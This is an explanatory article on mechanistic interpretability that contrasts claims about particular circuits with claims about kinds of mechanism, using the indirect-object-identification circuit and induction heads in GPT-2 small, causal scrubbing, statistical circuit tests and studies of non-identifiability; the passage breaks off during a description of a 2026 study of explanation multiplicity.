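# Specific circuit hypotheses and mechanism-class hypotheses in neural network interpretability

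## What separates a hypothesis about a particular circuit from one about a kind of mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is research into how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's design and training process, but training sets the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers on which the network's behaviour depends. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Researchers therefore propose that the trained network contains some structure, then test the proposal by intervening on the network's internal activity.

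Hypotheses in interpretability differ greatly in scope. A specific circuit hypothesis is a claim that named parts of one network carry out a stated behaviour in a stated way. A mechanism-class hypothesis is a claim that a network contains mechanisms of a described kind, without specifying which parts implement them. These labels are descriptive, as the field has no settled names for the two, and a single paper can contain both kinds of claim.

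### The parts of a transformer

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the residual stream is just the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

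Attention heads move information between positions. Leaving aside some rescaling, a head at position i gives each position j ≤ i a weight A(i, j), and adds Σⱼ A(i, j) M xⱼ to the residual stream at i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and M is a matrix learned in training. The head computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector computed at i with a "key" vector computed at each j. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights, which determine where the information comes from, are separable from M, which determines what the head carries over.

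The other main components are MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total.

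Heads and neurons are easy to identify, but they may not be the units the network computes with. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report that heads do too. Many researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its internal activity, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the property represented (positive sentiment, say) and for the neuron or direction that represents it. The ambiguity matters because the claim that a network represents sentiment is about content and leaves the location open, while the claim that a given direction in a given layer represents sentiment is about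 a particular part.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and formally defines a circuit as any subgraph containing at least one path from input to output. Almost any subgraph meets that definition, so a hypothesis about a particular circuit must also claim that this subgraph, rather than another, is responsible for the behaviour.

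The best-known example of a hypothesis about a particular circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small picks the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scores "Mary" higher than "John" in 99.3% of sentences of this type, and they proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain it.

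Wang and colleagues relied on two sorts of intervention. The first, ablation, removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammatical template and three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name is present but removes which name it is.

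Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the value it took on a different input. If the model's answer shifts when a head's output comes from a sentence with other names, that output carried information on which the answer depended. Wang and colleagues also introduced a narrower version, path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen routes. A researcher can change what head 4.11 passes to head 5.5 and leave its direct effect on everything else as it was. (The numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.)

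### One claim at four levels

Specific circuit hypotheses and mechanism-class hypotheses are the ends of a scale. One example, stated at four levels, shows how a researcher can move along it:

1. Networks reuse common algorithms.
2. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.
3. GPT-2 small has such heads in its middle layers.
4. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this, using information that heads 4.11 and 2.2 supply.

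There is reason to believe that networks reuse common algorithms. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect insights about one language model to carry over to others, partly because developers are converging on similar architectures. They also cite Cao and Yamins's principle that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge in how they function. These arguments suggest that a search for common algorithms could succeed, but they don't describe a mechanism to look for.

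The induction-head hypothesis is about a kind of mechanism. Elhage and colleagues found and named induction heads in small transformers without MLP layers. Suppose token A appears in a text followed by token B, and A later appears again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has already added to the residual stream at B's position a record that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to B and copies it, raising B's score as the next token. This account specifies how many kinds of head take part, the order in which they act and what passes between them, but it doesn't specify layer numbers or a particular model.

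The claim that GPT-2 small has induction heads in its middle layers specifies both a network and a region within it. Someone could instead specify just the region, by claiming that every language model has induction heads in its first half, or just the network, by claiming that GPT-2 small has one somewhere.

Wang and colleagues supply the most specific version. They noticed that two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attended from the second "John" to the token just after the first "John", as an induction head should. They then tested the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest attention of this kind, and heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the strongest attention to the immediately preceding token. These results support the specific claim on random text. In the sentences about Mary and John, the same heads have a different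 role. Later heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John" and as a sign that the name is a duplicate. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. Head 5.5 can therefore be an induction head without helping to pick Mary by copying the next token, which is why a specific circuit hypothesis needs a stated behaviour as well as named parts.

A true claim about a specific circuit implies only some of the broader claims. If heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, then GPT-2 small has induction heads in its middle layers, and induction heads exist. Showing that networks in general reuse the algorithm takes evidence from other networks. Wang and colleagues made a preliminary check of their own circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, with mixed results. A small set of heads again had a direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended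 to the two names.

### Generality, precision and timing

The induction-head example suggests that a broad hypothesis can also be precise. A claim is general if it could be true of many networks and parts, and precise if few observations would be compatible with it. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in general terms, as heads that match the current token to an earlier copy and move one place forward. From this they predicted that the heads would do the same on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the ordinary statistics of language give no help. They considered this probably the hardest available test, and the attention patterns matched the prediction.

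The description also constrains the weights. The matrix behind the head's attention has to match tokens with themselves, and the matrix behind its output has to raise the score of whatever token it receives. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues as a rough measure of both. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, whereas a matrix that copies its input should have mostly positive ones. When they plotted a two-layer model's heads on these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were positive. They warned that this is not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy. The description also implies that a model with one attention layer should have no induction heads of this type, because they need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues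 found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

A claim can also name an exact location and still predict little. Wang and colleagues list heads 5.8 and 5.9 as "fuzzy" induction heads. Head 5.9 attends to the token after the first "John" but also to tokens before that name. Head 5.8 attends to the right place more than to anything except the start of the text, but with a weight below 0.1. They conjecture that the two heads amplify a signal about position that other heads produce. Although this conjecture is about two specific heads, it gives us little basis for predicting what they should do on a new input.

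Whether someone stated a claim before or after seeing the data is also a separate question. Elhage and colleagues raised this kind of worry about their own result. They had picked out the induction heads because these interacted unusually strongly with an earlier head, and part of their later check used the same interaction. They replied that a strong interaction gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. This seems right, since they selected on the size of the interaction and tested its sign, but the analysis covers only one two-layer model.

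Whether a hypothesis came before or after the data also depends on which data is meant. Wang and colleagues found certain heads by their effect on the output, saw that on average 0.59 of their attention went to "Mary", and then guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to. The guess came after those observations but before the next experiment, in which they simulated each head attending fully to a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Both the guess and the test concerned particular heads, so the timing did not depend on how broad the claim was.

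### Two orders of search

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm the network carries out, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. Researchers can look for either one first.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret it. They usually check the first step by measuring circuit error, the share of inputs on which the subnetwork's output differs from the full network's. For the second step, they combine data analysis with human judgement, for instance by collecting the inputs that activate a component most strongly.

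In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers first write down an algorithm, then search the network's activations for something that plays the role of each of its variables. To test a match, they set a variable in the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, make the corresponding swap inside the network, and compare the two outputs. The rate of agreement, which Méloux and colleagues call intervention interchange accuracy, is 1 for a perfect match. Because the number of possible matches is enormous, Distributed Alignment Search uses gradient descent to look for good ones.

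A toy case makes the contrast concrete. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from "where", they listed the possible subnetworks, kept those that computed the function unaided, and asked which logic gates their neurons could stand for. Starting from "what", they could list the formulas that build exclusive-or out of AND, OR and NOT, 56 of them at a depth of three or less, and look for neurons that track the intermediate steps. (Neither order led to a unique explanation.)

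Nobody can make such a list for a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues say that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to try. This seems to be the main weakness of starting from the "what". Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), which turned out to use Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, and probably few would have listed it beforehand. The same review makes a closely related distinction between reverse engineering, which identifies the roles of given components, and concept-based interpretability, which looks for the components that fill given roles.

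Both specific hypotheses and mechanism-class hypotheses can come from starting with the "where" (locating components, then interpreting them) or the "what" (proposing an algorithm, then looking for components that implement it). Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to locate heads, interpreted them, and ended with a claim about 26 particular heads. Elhage and colleagues also began with a location, the heads in one small model that interacted strongly, but ended up describing a whole class of mechanisms. A researcher who proposes an algorithm for one task and matches it to particular neurons in one network starts from the "what" and arrives at a specific hypothesis. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for induction-like attention also starts from the "what", but the target is any member of a class.

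### Mechanism schemas

Philosophers of biology call a description of the intermediate sort a "mechanism schema". Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver used the term for an abstract description of a mechanism with places to be filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* includes their 2000 definition of mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they bring about regular changes from a starting condition to a final one. "DNA makes RNA, which makes protein" is a schema, which a biologist fills in by supplying a particular gene, its RNA transcript and the resulting protein.

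The account of induction heads is a schema with places for a previous-token head and a later head that uses its output. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that fill both. Once heads 5.5 and 6.9 looked like induction heads, the schema implied that earlier layers should contain previous-token heads that influenced their keys at the position after the first "John". Path patching to those keys turned up two main heads, 4.11 and 2.2, and both attended mainly to the previous token, as expected. Wang and colleagues thus used a general description to work out where to look for particular heads. They could not have done this with "networks reuse common algorithms", which describes no components to look for. It seems fair to call a claim a mechanism-class hypothesis only if it describes some entities and what they do.

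Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks with the discovery strategies of the life sciences. In this literature, two of these strategies, decomposition and localization, go back to Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the earliest clear statement of the modern philosophy of mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a capacity into sub-functions. Localization assigns a sub-function to a particular part, which turns a claim about a kind of part into a claim about a specific one. Kästner and Crook add recomposition, in which researchers rebuild the system from what they have learned.

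Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They grouped neurons in the early layers into families by what activated them, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back towards the input and found that simple edge filters fed into lines and early curves, which fed into the curve detectors. The whole circuit had about 50,000 parameters. A rival explanation was that these neurons responded to a limited set of curved objects. The team tested this with artificial curves and found that changing the fill and colour made no difference to the response. One of the researchers also set the weights of a new network by hand, following the inferred design, and it responded to images much as the original circuit did. This is evidence for the description of the mechanism, but because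 the new network contained none of InceptionV1's neurons, evidence about where the mechanism is located in InceptionV1 had to come from the experiments on that network.

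## How is a claim about one particular circuit tested, and what happens when it is?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for sentences about Mary and John is a good test case because the proposal specifies the circuit's parts and what each one does. They call the task indirect object identification (IOI). In the example that ends "John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice. They generated sentences from 15 templates filled with common first names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the indirect object ("Mary") minus its score for the subject ("John"). It averages 3.56 for GPT-2 small.

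They chose the task partly because it has a simple solution, which is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They hypothesize that particular attention heads carry out these steps.

### Seven classes of heads

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
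| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 and, less clearly, 0.10 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 and, less clearly, 5.8, 5.9 | Signal the same repeat, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
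| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little in the intact model; several copy "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that influenced those they had already found. To measure one head's effect on a chosen receiver, they ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence with that head's output taken from the copy and every other head held at its original output, and recorded the receiver's resulting input. In a final run, they inserted this altered input at the receiver and recomputed everything after it. If the logit difference drops a lot, the route from the head to the receiver carries information that the model uses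 for the task.

With the final scores as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues next used the name movers' queries as receivers, because queries help determine where heads attend. Four heads, called S-inhibition heads, strongly affected these queries. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads copy information from two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and the induction heads depend on the two previous-token heads.

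A further experiment examined what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Their output could identify the repeated name itself (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one signal or both pointed the wrong way. Inverting the token signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting the position signal took it to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John", and inverting both took it to −3.16. The results fit a simple sum:

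logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. T is 1 for the original token signal, −1 for an inverted one and 0 for a random name. The formula's mean error over the six combinations was 7% of the baseline. They fitted the formula after seeing the results, so it summarizes those results rather than predicting them, but it gives later researchers an exact claim to check.

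### Expected and unexpected parts

The rule for solving the task, known before the search, suggested that something must detect repeated names and something must copy the remaining one, but not which heads or layers would do so. The previous-token heads come closest to having been predicted, since the general account of induction heads implied that they should be there. Wang and colleagues also guessed that the position signal originates in the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tested this. Altering the position information in those heads' output produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

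Wang and colleagues also found other parts, including the negative name movers. These heads lower the score of the right answer, which the rule does not require. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's predictions and so reduce the penalty for confident mistakes.

The backup name movers were a bigger surprise. Since most classes contained several similar heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed a little before became the main contributors, and one of the negative name movers, 10.7, began to contribute positively. Of the heads that now had a direct effect, they kept as backup name movers the eight that belonged to no other class and passed a 2% threshold, which they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two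 attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

They suggest that the cause may be dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages it to tolerate missing parts. They do not establish this, or how the compensation works. Because the network can compensate for missing parts, deciding which heads belong to the circuit is partly a matter of choice, and an earlier abstract by Wang and colleagues gave 28 heads instead of 26.

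### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their circuit. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F of a set of parts is the average logit difference when only those parts work normally.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F(M) and F(C) are the logit differences of the model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. That figure reflects the MLP layers as well as the circuit's 26 heads, because the test ablated the other attention heads but left every MLP layer running. The model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is ablated, and the hypothesis doesn't cover what those layers contribute.

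A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, one alone would be perfectly faithful but only half of the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires the circuit to keep matching the model when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Checking every subset of 26 heads at every position is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the mismatch. The circuit did well on the first two, but the greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09, which is most of the model's original logit difference.

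Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter in at least one setting. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that, once K is removed, also removing v changes the logit difference substantially. Every part passed, but the threshold was low, and some parts changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The most useful check was probably the comparison with a smaller, "naive" circuit, which omits the backup heads, the negative name movers and the less clear members of other classes, leaving 13 heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found about equally serious failures in both circuits.

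Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the share of cases in which the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The share was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. This is good evidence that detecting duplicates matters, but weaker evidence for the particular heads, since, as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of the same trick without knowing the circuit.

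All these results concern the choice between two names. Later work still uses the task, including *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods that contains 40,000 generated IOI sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong and compares its findings with what is known about the circuit. The model's accuracy in that study was 79.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it ranked "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of sentences. Stricter scoring may account for much of the gap. The model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%, so a third word can rank first even when "Mary" ranks above "John". A circuit that perfectly explains the logit difference between the two names could therefore leave these errors unexplained.

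### Causal scrubbing

The criteria so far mostly test whether the listed parts are enough and whether each is needed. They are less good at testing whether each part computes what the hypothesis says it does. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did the IOI work, describes a test of both the list of parts and the computation assigned to each.

The researcher draws the hypothesis as a small diagram of computations and states which part of the network performs each step. For example, a network might receive three numbers and have to answer "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis might be that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, replacing some activations with activations from other inputs should not hurt the network's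 performance. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input because C is supposed to be irrelevant.

Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each part with an assigned role, it picks a random input from the data for which that part, under the hypothesis, should compute the same value as for the current input. It then repeats this for everything feeding into that part. Parts with no assigned role get activations from random inputs. The researcher then measures the loss, or how badly the model predicts, which should hardly change if the hypothesis is right.

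The swaps use real activations from other inputs. Redwood Research argues that this matches what researchers usually mean when they call a part unimportant, which is that it carries no information relevant to the task. Replacing such a part with a zero or a constant, as zero and mean ablation do, can still damage the network in ways that have nothing to do with the hypothesis.

Redwood Research tried the method on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The team first tested the textbook hypothesis, in which the induction head gets its query directly from the embedding of the current token, the content it copies directly from the embedding of the token it attends to, and its keys from earlier heads that attend to the previous token. On web text where induction was likely to help, this hypothesis recovered only 35% of the model's performance. The team then let the head match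 on three consecutive tokens instead of one, let the query and the copied content also depend on first-layer output at the same position, and treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token separately. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. These changes give a fairly concrete picture of what the textbook account leaves out, but the team made them in response to the first score, so the 86% is less impressive than it would have been on a first attempt.

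A score of this kind is hard to interpret on its own, because a vague hypothesis can score higher than a detailed one that is closer to the truth. In a small model that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood Research tested a general claim about which three heads matter, together with two more detailed claims about how those heads work. The general claim scored 88% with one of the detailed claims, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. Adding detail permits more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so the hypothesis has more chances to fail.

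Wrong hypotheses can also pass. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a part detects. The test can also overrate a hypothesis that ignores parts working against the behaviour. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example. Scrubbing them out stops them from suppressing the right answer, and the resulting gain can hide losses elsewhere.

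Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later scrubbed the IOI circuit. He left every MLP layer available on every path and gave all heads outside the circuit inputs from sentences with other names. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, described the IOI results as mediocre in a comment on Redwood Research's post. He still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, and concluded that highly faithful explanations of realistic models are probably out of reach and that researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter reported that explanations of small modular-arithmetic networks had held up well under scrubbing, so the poor scores are not simply due to an impossible test.

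### Tests with a null hypothesis

A faithfulness gap of 0.46 is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) provides comparisons through statistical tests. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, a default claim that is rejected only if the data make it implausible.

Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

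- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. Formally, |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε, where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's and ε is 0.1.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores. Any dependence suggests that task-relevant information survives outside the circuit.
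- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis, for each connection in the circuit, is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant connection does, at least 90% of the time. To get irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove pieces of those.

In all three tests the null hypothesis favours the circuit, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject that hypothesis. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because a test with too little data can miss a real fault. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests do this. The minimality test is also lenient, because correcting for the number of connections tested makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis for any one connection.

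The tests covered six circuits. Two were hand-coded using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the true circuits were known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of a given symbol. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer model. The docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

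| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both circuits | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Pass, but disputed |
| IOI | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (0.07) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

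The caption of the original results table seems inconsistent with these definitions. It says that a tick marks a rejected null hypothesis, which would mean that the hand-coded circuits failed. But the text says that these circuits match the ideal, and the appendix counts a retained null hypothesis as a pass, so the ticks must mark passes. The version that Shi and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024 has the same caption. It also still contradicts itself about whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main text says it is, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits are, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections stand out from irrelevant ones.

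The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that was very slightly worse on every input would fail. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

Two other, more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones, and rejecting the null hypothesis in either test is evidence for the circuit. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. In the partial necessity test, it is that ablating the proposed circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time.

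All four discovered circuits did well on sufficiency. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. These percentages shouldn't be used to rank the circuits. A random selection is unlikely to include every important connection when there are hundreds, so a large circuit can beat larger random circuits than a small one can.

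In the test of partial necessity, ablating any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than ablating random connections from outside that circuit. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, ablating the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random, which seems fair.

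### Interpreting a failure

Because a specific circuit hypothesis gives each part a role, a failed test can show which role is wrong. The 35% score for induction led Redwood Research to particular routes missing from the hypothesis, and the minimality test identifies individual connections. Some failures are less informative. The independence test can show that something outside the circuit carries relevant information, but not where that information is. For the IOI circuit, the greedy search found sets of heads that mixed several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not make sense of most of these sets.

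A circuit can also fail a test because of how the researcher removed parts of the model. Shi and colleagues found that, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, but not when they set activations to zero. A likely explanation is that replacing every activation gives the model's answer to the other sentence, which favours neither "Mary" nor "John", while replacing only some can push the model towards the wrong name.

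The choice of ablation also complicates comparisons between circuits. Shi and colleagues tested the induction circuit, which performed best among the discovered circuits, by setting activations to zero, the same method an automated search had used to find it. They tested the IOI circuit with activations from other sentences, whereas its discoverers had used averages. They acknowledge that circuits are not robust to such changes, which is also one reason different analysts can find different circuits for the same behaviour.

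Backup heads create a different problem, because they can compensate for the heads that an ablation removes. Suppose someone claimed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 supply the name, and tested this by ablating them. A 5% drop in the logit difference would look like a refutation, even though these heads supply most of the answer in the intact model. Path patching found them because it holds every other head at its original output while it measures a direct effect, so the backups cannot respond. Ablation measures how well the network performs without the heads rather than what they normally contribute.

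A specific circuit hypothesis therefore needs to state whether it covers only the intact network or damaged versions as well. If it covers only the intact network, the eight backup heads hardly belong in the IOI circuit. But leaving them out is a mistake under the completeness criterion, which compares the circuit with the model after parts of both are removed.

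## Why can one behaviour yield many different circuits?

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit for completeness because a model might contain two copies of the same mechanism. Such duplication is one case of non-identifiability, in which several explanations meet the same criteria equally well. If non-identifiability is common, a circuit that passes every test can be only one of many that would pass.

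### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main exclusive-or example used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for where the computation happens, and found 85 circuits that made no errors when run alone. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons, and often more than one gate fitted the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we set the cut-off at 1.5. They kept every interpretation that also allowed a consistent interpretation of the later neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

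When they started from the "what", they tested just two of the 56 possible formulas. They found 159 ways to match the formulas' steps to neurons with perfect intervention interchange accuracy. Both formulas had such matches.

Some of these differences matter more than others. Méloux and colleagues ignored trivial relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1, but counted two circuits as different even if they differed only by one superfluous connection. The most serious result is probably that both formulas passed the interchange test, which should be harder to pass by accident than a test without interventions.

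The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates, so a network with many tasks may also have fewer explanations for each task. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers.

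### Unstable searches in larger networks

Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2 small, but researchers can repeat a search under slightly different conditions and see whether the result changes. Most automated searches give each connection an importance score, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the highest-scoring connections. The score for one input is the change in the model's output when that connection carries its activation from an altered input instead.

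These scores vary a lot between inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. When the scores were estimated from gradients, a popular shortcut that avoids rerunning the model for every connection, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

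They then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original with replacement, and reran the search on each. They compared circuits using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Circuits were more stable across fresh datasets and rephrased prompts, with overlaps of about 0.8.

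Changing the search settings could matter even more. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, two sets of settings gave circuits for the greater-than task that shared only 9% of their connections, yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. Circuits for the IOI task in the same model also overlapped little, but every one disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so they were hardly rival explanations of the behaviour.

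As noted in the same analysis, this kind of instability does not prove non-identifiability. A search may give different results because it has too little data or uses a poor approximation. More computation could fix both problems, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data.

### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the largest study of such choices so far. It examines whether two competent analysts who study the same behaviour with the same software, but with different reasonable settings, would reach the same conclusion. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the analysis plan and the criteria for success in advance.

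Mahale varied seven choices in the search for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small: the objective that guides the search, the type of ablation, the altered inputs, the measure of faithfulness, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but every run with one of the search objectives crashed, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

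A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Each statement gave where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).

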